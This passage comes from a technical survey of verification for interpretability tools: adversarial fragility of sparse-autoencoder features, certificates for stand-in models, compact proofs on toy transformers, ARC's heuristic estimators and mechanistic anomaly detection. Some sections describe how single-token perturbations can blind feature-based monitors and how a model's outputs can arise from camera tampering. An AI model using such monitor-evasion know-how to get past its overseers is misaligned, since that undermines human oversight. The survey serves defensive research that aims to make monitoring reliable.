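| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

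For the GPT-2 autoencoder, 0.27 means the two lists share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means they share about two. GPT-2's transcoder was the most stable stand-in when one word was replaced with a synonym, so the fragility does not depend only on the model.

These figures make the features look somewhat more fragile than the paraphrases alone would. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around them, and searched the whole box for the point with the least overlap. That point can combine values from different paraphrases, so there may be no actual sentence that produces it. This weakness affects their most striking example, a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample, in which four of the eight most active features had biological labels. When they searched the box for small changes, such as "someone" to "somebody", they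 found a point where none of those four remained among the eight most active. The box certainly contains such a point, but it doesn't follow that the word "somebody" would have misled an auditor.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) changed the text itself in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. In their main experiment, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, changing one deliberately chosen token reduced overlap with the original features to between 20 and 30 percent. They could switch off about 90 percent of the individual features they targeted.

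Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' own activations to detect one broad property of a text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the changes, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, so the activations still contained information that the autoencoder's feature list no longer showed clearly. This is good evidence that the problem was in the autoencoders, but only for the broad properties tested, since other information in the activations may have changed.

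Ordinary, non-adversarial rewording changed the active features less. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, between 66 and 73 percent of the active features stayed the same on average, and none of the individual features they had selected switched on or off. To test switching off, they had selected each text's most active features, so the strongest features seem to stay active after a synonym replacement even when weaker ones don't. The two studies roughly agree on the Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, where Ladner and Althoff's 0.62 corresponds to about 77 percent of the list and Li and colleagues found 71 to 73 percent.

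Li and colleagues think that, for now, autoencoder features may be unsuitable for monitoring. They say their results should not be taken as a rejection of autoencoders, and that better methods might separate the reliable features from the rest.

### A certificate for the stand-in

A stable list of features is not enough. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would score a perfect overlap, whatever the model was doing. They therefore ask the verifier to prove that the stand-in matches the model. Let H be a box of activations at one layer. The stand-in is δ-equivalent to the model on H if, for every h in H,

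‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder.

SAE(h) and TC(h) are the outputs of the stand-ins, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any number in the list. Suppose a transcoder for the detector has only one feature, h1, labeled "threat". Its error is the gap found earlier for h1 alone, so δ is 0 for echoes up to 0.9, but 0.5 over the whole range.

To check the condition, Ladner and Althoff run both the original part and its stand-in and subtract one output from the other, much as Hadad and colleagues joined a circuit to its network. The verifier then bounds this difference network over the box. Thousands of features would normally make this slow, but a stand-in has only one nonlinear layer between two linear steps. Given the range of each feature, the verifier can enclose the nonlinear layer between straight lines and multiply everything out into a single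 768-by-768 matrix plus an error term. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the worst error, since the worst error must be at least as large as any error the search finds. The verifier gives an upper bound. For overlap, where the worst case is the smallest value, the search gives the upper bound and the verifier gives the lower one. The next table shows the median bounds on δ at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features.

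| Paraphrase | Largest error found by search | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All synonyms | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Full rephrasing | 0.187 | 1.935 |

This autoencoder keeps only the 32 most active features. For the full rephrasings, the verifier could not determine in advance, for almost any feature, whether it would be among those 32. This helps explain why the certified limit is ten times the largest error found.

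At layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified limit for the autoencoder was typically below 1, which is about how much the same inputs changed the model's own residual stream. The limit grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt anyone can interpret the features meaningfully. The errors found by search also grew, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase.

### Training a stand-in to be verifiable

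Ordinary training rewards an autoencoder for copying the activations it sees, but not for staying accurate between them. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with an added penalty. During training, a verifier-like calculation encloses all the errors possible within a box, and the penalty grows with the size of that enclosure. This verification-aware training reduced the certified limit by about 90 percent. The number of active features per token also fell from 74 to 14, and accuracy on the original sentences fell slightly.

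Even after the 90 percent reduction from retraining, the median certified limit on the autoencoder's error was about 50, and for a quarter of the test sentences it was above 870. The boxes had a median half-width of only 0.69, so the certificate allows an error about 70 times as large as the distance the activations can move from the centre of the box. Like the claim that h1 is sufficient within 0.5, the certificate is too loose to be useful.

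The benefit of retraining also depended on the size of the box. When Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box with a half-width of 0.1, retraining lowered the median limit from 320 to 95. With a half-width of 0.01, retraining raised it from 11 to 30. The training seems to give up some accuracy near the original sentence for better behaviour further away.

Even with the retrained autoencoder, only two or three of the original top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout a box. Before φ is applied, each feature's value is a linear function of the activations, so the verifier can calculate its exact range over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Because only 14 features are active on average, the top 20 will often include inactive ones. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, but two or three is still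 a poor result.

Ladner and Althoff think the loss comes mostly from the model. GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction on 21 percent of the one-synonym paraphrases, and an accurate stand-in should change with it. This explanation is reasonable but limited, because the prediction stayed the same on the other 79 percent. Some of the loss may come from the autoencoder, as it did for Li and colleagues, and some from points in the box that no sentence produces.

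Retraining may also make a feature's label inaccurate, because the label summarises the texts that activated the original feature and the retrained feature may respond to different ones. An auditor who relied on the old labels would have a certificate of how well the features reproduce the activations, but not of what the features mean.

### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these certificates covers one layer. Its box comes from the activations that Ladner and Althoff recorded for a sample of paraphrases. The guarantee doesn't extend back to the text, because a paraphrase outside the sample could produce activations outside the box. A complete proof would start from all the allowed wordings and calculate the range of possible activations layer by layer, but the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful.

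They propose proving the layers separately and joining the proofs. The verifier would show that every activation in one layer's box leads to a point inside the next layer's box, and so on through the model. If every stand-in also had a small δ on its own box, the guarantee would cover the whole model. They haven't achieved this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small, and larger boxes are much harder to certify. When they widened the uniform boxes from 0.1 to 0.5, the median limit for the retrained autoencoder rose from 95 to about 18,000. They hope to close the gap by using more computation and retraining the model itself, which might make it easier to verify but less capable.

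A stand-in could pass all these tests and still lack the feature that matters. The detector's one-feature transcoder is δ-equivalent within 0.25 for echoes up to 0.95, but it has no feature for h2, so an auditor reading it at (0.93, 0.2) would miss a real alarm. Ladner and Althoff recognise this risk and suggest treating a δ that stays large despite training as a sign of too few features. That would reveal a missing feature with a large effect on the activations, but it could miss one with a small effect, which can still decide the output near a threshold.

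A faithful stand-in doesn't show that the model uses the stand-in's features either. An autoencoder has to copy everything in a layer, whether or not later layers use it. One trained on the detector's three units could copy the idle h3 perfectly, through a feature correctly labelled "closing speed", and the alarm still wouldn't depend on it. A transcoder is closer to what an engineer needs because it reproduces a computation, but later layers may not use all of that computation's result. To certify that the model uses a feature, she would have to trace the feature's effect to the output, which in a language model requires a proof that covers every later layer.

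## Proofs that follow a reverse-engineered mechanism

A verifier works through a network layer by layer without using the method the network has learned, which is one reason its ranges grow so wide. Researchers who have worked out that method can use it to decide which inputs a proof must treat separately and which it can handle together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a network small enough to understand almost completely. Their proofs cover every possible input instead of only a small neighbourhood or box.

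Each theorem states that the network's accuracy, averaged over all inputs, is at least b. The proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. If a researcher misunderstands the network, the theorem is therefore still true, but b is low. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

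The program can prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy without using any understanding of how the network works. It can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy, or do nothing and return a bound of zero. It can also run the network on half the inputs and, if the network gets them all right, prove an accuracy of at least 50 percent with half the work. A proof based on understanding should give a higher bound than this for the same amount of work.

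### The largest of four numbers

The network is a transformer with a single attention head and no MLP. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 percent of the sequences, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

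The attention head determines how much the last position draws on each of the four numbers. Its copying weights then turn this information into a score for each of the 64 possible answers. A direct path also connects the last number to the output.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, whatever the last number is. Except for numbers below about 7, the copying weights then favour the attended number over the average alternative by about 22 points. Position and the direct path have little effect.

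By these averages, when the input is 5, 18, 20, 19, the head gives 73 percent of its attention to 20, 21 percent to 19, 6 percent to 18 and almost none to 5. The answer 20 beats 19 by about 11 points. When the input is 20, 19, 19, 19, the three copies of 19 together receive 47 percent of the attention, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. The direct path typically contributes about 2.5 points, which could change the answer. Close runners-up like these make it hard to prove the model's accuracy with little compute.

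### From the mechanism to a lower bound

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, which is most extreme when all the weight falls on one extreme item. Applied crudely, this proves only that accuracy is at least zero, because the worst case gives the largest number no attention. Gross and colleagues proved a more careful version for transformers of this design. To show that the network is right on a sequence, one only needs to check related sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The program goes through these triples and assumes the worst order for each. They call this the cubic proof because the number of triples grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

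Listing the triples would take too much computation for the subcubic proofs, so they go through pairs of the largest and last numbers and treat all the numbers well below the largest as one case. For each case, the program calculates the least attention the largest number could receive and the largest contribution the other numbers could make to a wrong answer, even if no single sequence combines the two. If the model would still output the largest number under these conditions, every sequence in the case counts as right. Sequences whose next-largest number is too close to the largest count as wrong.

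Some subcubic proofs also avoid calculating the full table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so the proofs use a rank-one approximation, which describes almost the whole table with the single pattern that larger numbers score higher. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and the program bounds the remainder.

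In the table, v is the vocabulary size (64), K is the sequence length (4), and d is the network width (32). The operation counts are estimates.

| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᴷ⁺¹·K·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³·K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | v²·K² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, rank-one attention | v²·K² + v·d² + v²·d | 2²² | 67.5% |
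| Same, with the cheapest bound on the remainder | v²·K² + v·d + v²·d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. With the same number of operations, brute force would prove an accuracy of less than 0.01 percent. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. These lower figures mean that the proof can't rule out failure on some sequences, not that the network fails on them.

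Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. Small technical choices had large effects. For instance, a program that minimises each term of a sum separately can ignore how the terms are related, as interval bounds did in the missile detector. Removing a technique that reduces this error lowered the subcubic bound from 70 to 35 percent.

The strategies also worked on longer sequences. In another 604 networks, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1 percent for five numbers, 91.4 percent for ten and 88.4 percent for twenty, each in under two minutes. Brute force on twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. This is good evidence that proofs can cover far more inputs than anyone could test, at least for a task this simple. The proofs do not yet cover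 the network exactly as it runs, because they assume exact arithmetic and Gross and colleagues left the effects of rounding to future work.

### Does a short proof show that the network uses the mechanism?

The brute-force proof establishes accuracy without referring to attention or copying, so proving that a model performs well doesn't show that it relies on the intended representation. Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs are different because they both require and provide an understanding of the mechanism. They propose grading explanations by the length and tightness of their proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts this idea as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

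Part of their evidence is a count of the numbers that a proof leaves unexplained and has to check one by one. The count is 2³⁰ for brute force (64 scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences), 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, and about 2¹² for the rank-one proofs. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer numbers unexplained, but this is partly built into the measure, because checking numbers one by one makes a proof longer.

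A comparison between networks is more convincing. When Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of rank-one proof to all 151 networks, those whose attention fitted the single pattern better tended to get higher bounds. In one class of proofs, the fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bounds. The proofs were the same length, so the difference came from how well the explanation matched the network.

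However, a short proof can reflect the architecture more than the learned mechanism, and someone has to read the proof to find out which. The cubic proof accounts for most of the reduction in length, yet it relies mainly on how attention works in any transformer of this design. Gross and colleagues concede in an appendix that their proofs reveal little about what the model is doing until the rank-one step, which doesn't reduce the number of operations at this size. They also didn't find a shorter description of the copying weights, so every proof has to multiply them out.

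Even a proof that uses a learned mechanism may show only that the mechanism is sufficient. An engineer could prove from h2 alone that the missile detector's alarm sounds for every input within 0.02 of the missile at (1, 0.9). She could also prove it from h1 alone, in as few steps, because h1 is at least 0.86 for all of those inputs. Neither proof shows that the alarm relies on the unit used in the proof.

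Under certain conditions, a proof of performance can also show that the network's answer depends on the mechanism. Gross and colleagues compare their method to patching with the worst possible values: the program assumes that the unexplained parts of the network take the most harmful values they can, and checks that the answer is still right. Suppose it allows those parts the same full range of values on every input it counts as answered correctly, and that the right answer varies between these inputs. Then the unexplained parts can't determine the answer. Swapping the mechanism's state between two such inputs would have to change the answer accordingly, so the proof would guarantee the result of an interchange intervention for every such pair.

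The engineer's two proofs don't meet these conditions, because the right answer is "alarm" throughout that neighbourhood. The rank-one proof nearly meets them for attention, since the answer holds even when whatever the pattern leaves out takes its worst value. But this is true for only about two thirds of the sequences, and the proof shows nothing about how the copying works.

A proved average can hide rare failures such as the moonrise, just as a low failure rate in testing can. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) raised a similar worry about rare disasters with Gross. Gross replied that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound each one, so researchers can use the same strategy to give dangerous cases more weight or to try to prove that no failing input exists. He said the bounds might then be much worse.

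### How small errors add up

The main obstacle to short proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Any simple description of a network leaves small errors with no identifiable pattern. These errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they don't.

Suppose a layer holds 100 numbers, and each number in the next layer is a weighted sum of all of them, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 whose signs look random. If each of the 100 numbers is too high or too low by 0.001, each sum contains 100 errors of 0.0001. With random signs, these errors typically total about 0.001, so the error stays roughly the same size from layer to layer. A proof that uses only the size of the weights has to assume that all 100 errors have the same sign, which makes the total 0.01.

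| Layers | Typical error | Error the proof must allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 10 |

The missile detector's alarm threshold is 0.25. If these numbers fed into its output, the proof would be useless after three layers, even though the typical error would still be less than half a percent of the threshold. Multiplying out all the weights would reveal the cancellation, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

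The same thing happened in the real network. Its table of attention scores is a product of four smaller tables of weights. A rank-one approximation of the product has a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. If so, a correct explanation of the mechanism could still produce a useless bound.

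Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of measuring explanations because proofs are so hard to get. He thinks a little more training may suppress the simplest kind of noise, which comes from parts of the network that do nothing. Noise from parts that do useful work elsewhere is harder to deal with. For example, random directions in a layer with many units are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they hardly interfere, but proving this requires comparing every pair. He suggests rearranging the network so that the directions are spread out systematically. He said he hadn't met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but most of this was still a plan. Another approach, using heuristic arguments, is to estimate how errors usually combine and give up the worst-case guarantee.

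### Two explanations of the same networks

If compact proofs can grade explanations, they should be able to separate rival explanations of the same network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, had a suitable case. The networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, and therefore 14,400 pairs. (Mathematicians call such a collection of operations a group.)

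Two earlier teams had explained these networks differently. One found that each unit responds identically to all the rearrangements in certain blocks, called cosets. The other described the units using matrices that represent the rearrangements, but did not explain what the ReLUs do.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations. Each unit corresponds to a pair of points from a small set, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each rearrangement permutes the points in that set. If every pair of points has a unit, and all the units project the points onto the same direction, the network has a symmetry by which its performance on one pair of inputs determines its performance on every other pair.

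The proof builds an idealised network with exactly this symmetry, so one run is enough to find the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. The program then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Whenever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also give the right answer. The lower bound on accuracy is the share of input pairs for which this holds.

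The researchers trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The difference is small but would grow with the size of the group. The bound was zero for roughly half the networks. When the researchers inspected those networks, they found that many lacked some of the pairs or did not use a single direction, so the failed proofs had revealed real gaps in the explanation. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average bound was 91.7 percent.

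Proofs based on the coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. Its supporters had intervened on the units, and the results had seemed to favour the explanation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still seemed to favour it, so in this case a proof was a more discriminating test than patching.

They caution that a bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one. A person has to turn the informal explanation into a program, and may write one that gives a looser bound than necessary. The bound for the coset explanation was zero even though the explanation was partly right.

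### Addition as an area under a curve

The proofs about attention-only transformers did not have to deal with MLPs, which make up a large part of most language models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. This network averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point at half the angle of their sum. The MLP then has to double that angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed that it does so, but only by trying every input.

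Yip and colleagues explained how. As the number of units grows, the MLP's sum over its units approaches an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer, and k is a frequency that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The real MLP has 512 units, and each contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

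This explanation leads to a bound that takes little computation. Apart from a simple linear part, which the researchers handled separately, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the top of a narrow rectangle can't be far from the curve. Adding up the possible errors takes one pass through the units and covers every a, b and c. For the four main frequencies, the bound on the relative error was between 48 and 70 percent, and anything below 100 percent counts as informative. The actual error was between 3 and 5 percent.

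The bounds were 11 to 16 times too large. Yip and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles fit together. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no computationally efficient way to account for this. The bounds also concern the accuracy of only one calculation inside the network, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly.

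The study also shows that a valid bound on the main calculation does not rule out the network using something else as well. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and the main signal is weak. According to the explanation, the network's scores should weaken too, but they mostly didn't. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker component in most units, usually at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer when the main signal fades.

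### Proofs from automatically found features

In each of these studies, people had to work out a mechanism and write a proof for one kind of task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to automate this in principle. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The features predict the model's output, and the proof must bound how far the model's actual output can differ from that prediction.

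The bound builds up from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error,

where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in every layer, an error in the first layer's input would count 256 times after eight layers. New errors arise largely because features interact. When several features feed into one ReLU, its output is not the sum of what each would produce alone.

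To reduce these interactions, the researchers penalised them while training a crosscoder on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Without the penalty, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30 percent of the total feature input to an MLP unit. With a strong penalty, it accounted for 80 percent, but the reconstruction error rose by about 20 percent. With a milder penalty, when the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit in the model's second layer, the reconstruction retained 63 percent of its benefit to the model's predictions, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

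The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model. Other researchers have worked with larger networks by restricting their analysis to small regions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of attention heads in pretrained transformers, but only in a bounded neighbourhood of each input.

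## Heuristic estimates where proof is out of reach

A proof about a large network has to allow for many small errors all adding up in the same direction, even though they rarely do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to drop that requirement. Its researchers try to deduce from a network's weights how it will probably behave, and they revise the answer when someone points out a pattern they missed. ARC has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

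### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out the basic rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If you know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, you estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying the two probabilities.

Suppose one unit in a radar network is active on 30 percent of inputs and another on 50 percent. The default estimate that both are active is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Then an engineer notices that both units respond to strong echoes, which make up half of all inputs. On strong echoes the units are active 55 and 90 percent of the time, and on weak ones 5 and 10 percent. She can now presume independence within each half:

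0.5 × (0.55 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.25

Her estimate has risen from 0.15 to 0.25, and a further argument could change it again. A proof that used just the two original percentages could show only that the answer lies between 0 and 0.3.

Mathematicians often reason this way about questions they can't settle. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is, there should be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs up to N in which both are prime. Accounting for known connections between the two raises this estimate by about 30 percent. The estimate suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. But the same argument predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, when the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Christiano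 and colleagues conclude that the probability attached to an estimate accounts for bad luck, but not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

### What an estimator should do

A program that checks proofs has no opinion until it sees a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good one should have:

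- Its guess for a known constant is that constant.
- Its guess for a sum is the sum of its guesses.
- It respects proofs.
- Irrelevant arguments don't move it.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It presumes independence where no argument suggests a connection.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint of whatever bounds people have proved. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four possible combinations is true, but the midpoint rule gives each a probability of one half, for a total of 2 instead of 1. So an engineer can't get a sensible estimate by taking the midpoint of a verifier's loose bounds.

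Even a perfect estimator would sometimes become less accurate when given more information. If three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, the natural guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 moves the guess to 1, which is further from the true sum if the other two are −1. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), proposes another standard, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

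### Means and covariances, layer by layer

ARC's methods apply the presumption to a network by tracking how its activations are distributed instead of the range of values they can take. A simple version keeps the mean and variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and is zero if they are independent.

In the earlier example of noise, 100 numbers each had an error of about 0.001, and the next layer added them up with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the errors average zero, the variance of the total error is

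Σ wᵢ²·Var(eᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ·Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different errors. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero and the first is 100 × 0.1² × 0.001² = 0.001². The typical error is therefore still 0.001. If the errors really did line up with the signs of the weights, the covariance terms would raise the total to 0.01², and the estimate would match the worst case. The method gives up the guarantee, but an argument that the errors are connected still has somewhere to go in the calculation.

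The ReLUs are harder, because their effect depends on the whole distribution of their inputs. The simple version treats those inputs as normally distributed. This is usually a good approximation in a wide layer, because each input is a sum of many small contributions. For example, a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean about 0.40 and variance about 0.34.

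Approximating a network's output as normally distributed can give a poor estimate when the network is tiny. If the missile detector's inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, its output has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.28. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation would exceed the alarm threshold 42 percent of the time. But the alarm sounds on only 30 percent of inputs, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

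More elaborate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how the distribution departs from normal. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the covariances.

### Comparisons with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that, given a short explanation of a network's structure, does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. With enough time to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator should achieve a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. The full version requires the estimator to answer a family of randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

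The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator answers 100/2ⁿ until it gets an argument that explains the other outputs.

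This approach could be very useful for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three events separately takes about three million. This reduction in runs depends entirely on the events being independent, though, and the programs in Butler and Finelli's account failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

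The best evidence so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They used untrained ReLU networks with random weights and 256 units per layer, and estimated each output's average over normally distributed inputs. They checked these estimates against averages from about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, their best methods had about 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the methods did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

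The estimates become less accurate with depth but more accurate with width. When Wu and colleagues tracked cumulants up to order K, the squared error in wide networks shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. They also proved that for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, one version needs less arithmetic than sampling by a factor of n, provided the target error is small enough. The theorem concerns the average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the estimate for any one network. The advantage also didn't carry over to measured running time, because minor operations took up most of the running time in their code.

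ARC's test of rare events matters more for a warning system. ARC changed the last nonlinear step to report whether a unit exceeded 3, which almost never happens in some networks. The test allowed about as much compute as sampling needs for 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. ARC's method had a typical relative error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. This is strong evidence that heuristics can estimate the probability of failures that testing would miss, at least in random networks.

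Trained networks are different because training creates the kind of connections that the default estimate assumes are absent. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and they suggest this may be because their guarantees don't extend to partly trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), covers trained language models with one to four layers. Estimates from the models' internals predicted rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but worse than more sophisticated methods that treat the model as a black box. ARC says that good estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained networks.

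In May 2026 ARC and the competition site AIcrowd opened a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with $100,000 in prizes. The rules allow any method, including sampling, though ARC expects the best ones to avoid it. Early results are mixed on that point:

- In a round with 32-layer networks, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The entry ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, which owes nothing to the structure of any particular network. The score also includes a bonus for unused computation.
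- On networks of 16 layers and 1,024 units, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that a blend of three quarters covariance propagation and one quarter sampling did better than either alone.

The contestants measured both results on public sets of networks, but the final ranking will use new sets. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

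### Alarms that sound for the usual reason

These estimates are averages over many inputs, so even an accurate one doesn't identify the mechanism that produced a particular output. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using the same kind of explanation on single inputs. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. Given a trusted set of examples in which nobody tampered with the cameras, an engineer could ask whether a new prediction arises for the same reason as the trusted ones.

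Here f(x) is the number the model computes from an input x, D is the trusted set, and x* is the new input. ARC asks how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D comes from the mechanisms that explain how f varies on D. This is close to the claim of use, applied to one input at a time. If D contains only echoes up to 0.9, h1 explains all the variation in the missile detector's output on D. At moonrise the output is 0.5 and h1 contributes nothing to it, so the engineer should distrust the alarm.

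Trusted data are seldom that clean. ARC therefore suggests choosing a number ε larger than the share of the behaviour on D that bad mechanisms could account for. Any selection of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour might be the complete set of good ones. For a new input, the engineer takes whichever of these selections explains the least of the behaviour on that input and treats the unexplained part as suspicious.

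Suppose h1 accounts for 98 percent of the detector's output on the trusted set, and h2 for the other 2 percent. If ε is 5 percent, h1 qualifies by itself, and because it explains none of the output at moonrise, the alarm looks anomalous. If ε is 1 percent, every qualifying selection must include h2, which explains the moonrise alarm completely, so the method classifies the alarm as normal. To choose ε, the engineer needs to estimate roughly how often the bad mechanism was active in her data, which is hard to do for a mechanism she hasn't thought of.

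ARC considers false alarms on good but novel behaviour a more severe problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, then a clever defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe, and the method might flag it just as it flags tampering. One possible remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is really there, both readings trace back to that single fact, while a thief has to fake each reading separately. Agreement between sensors can therefore rule out tampering without showing what the representation means. At Thule, the moon crossed both of the radar's fans, so the two readings had a common cause in the world even though there was no missile.

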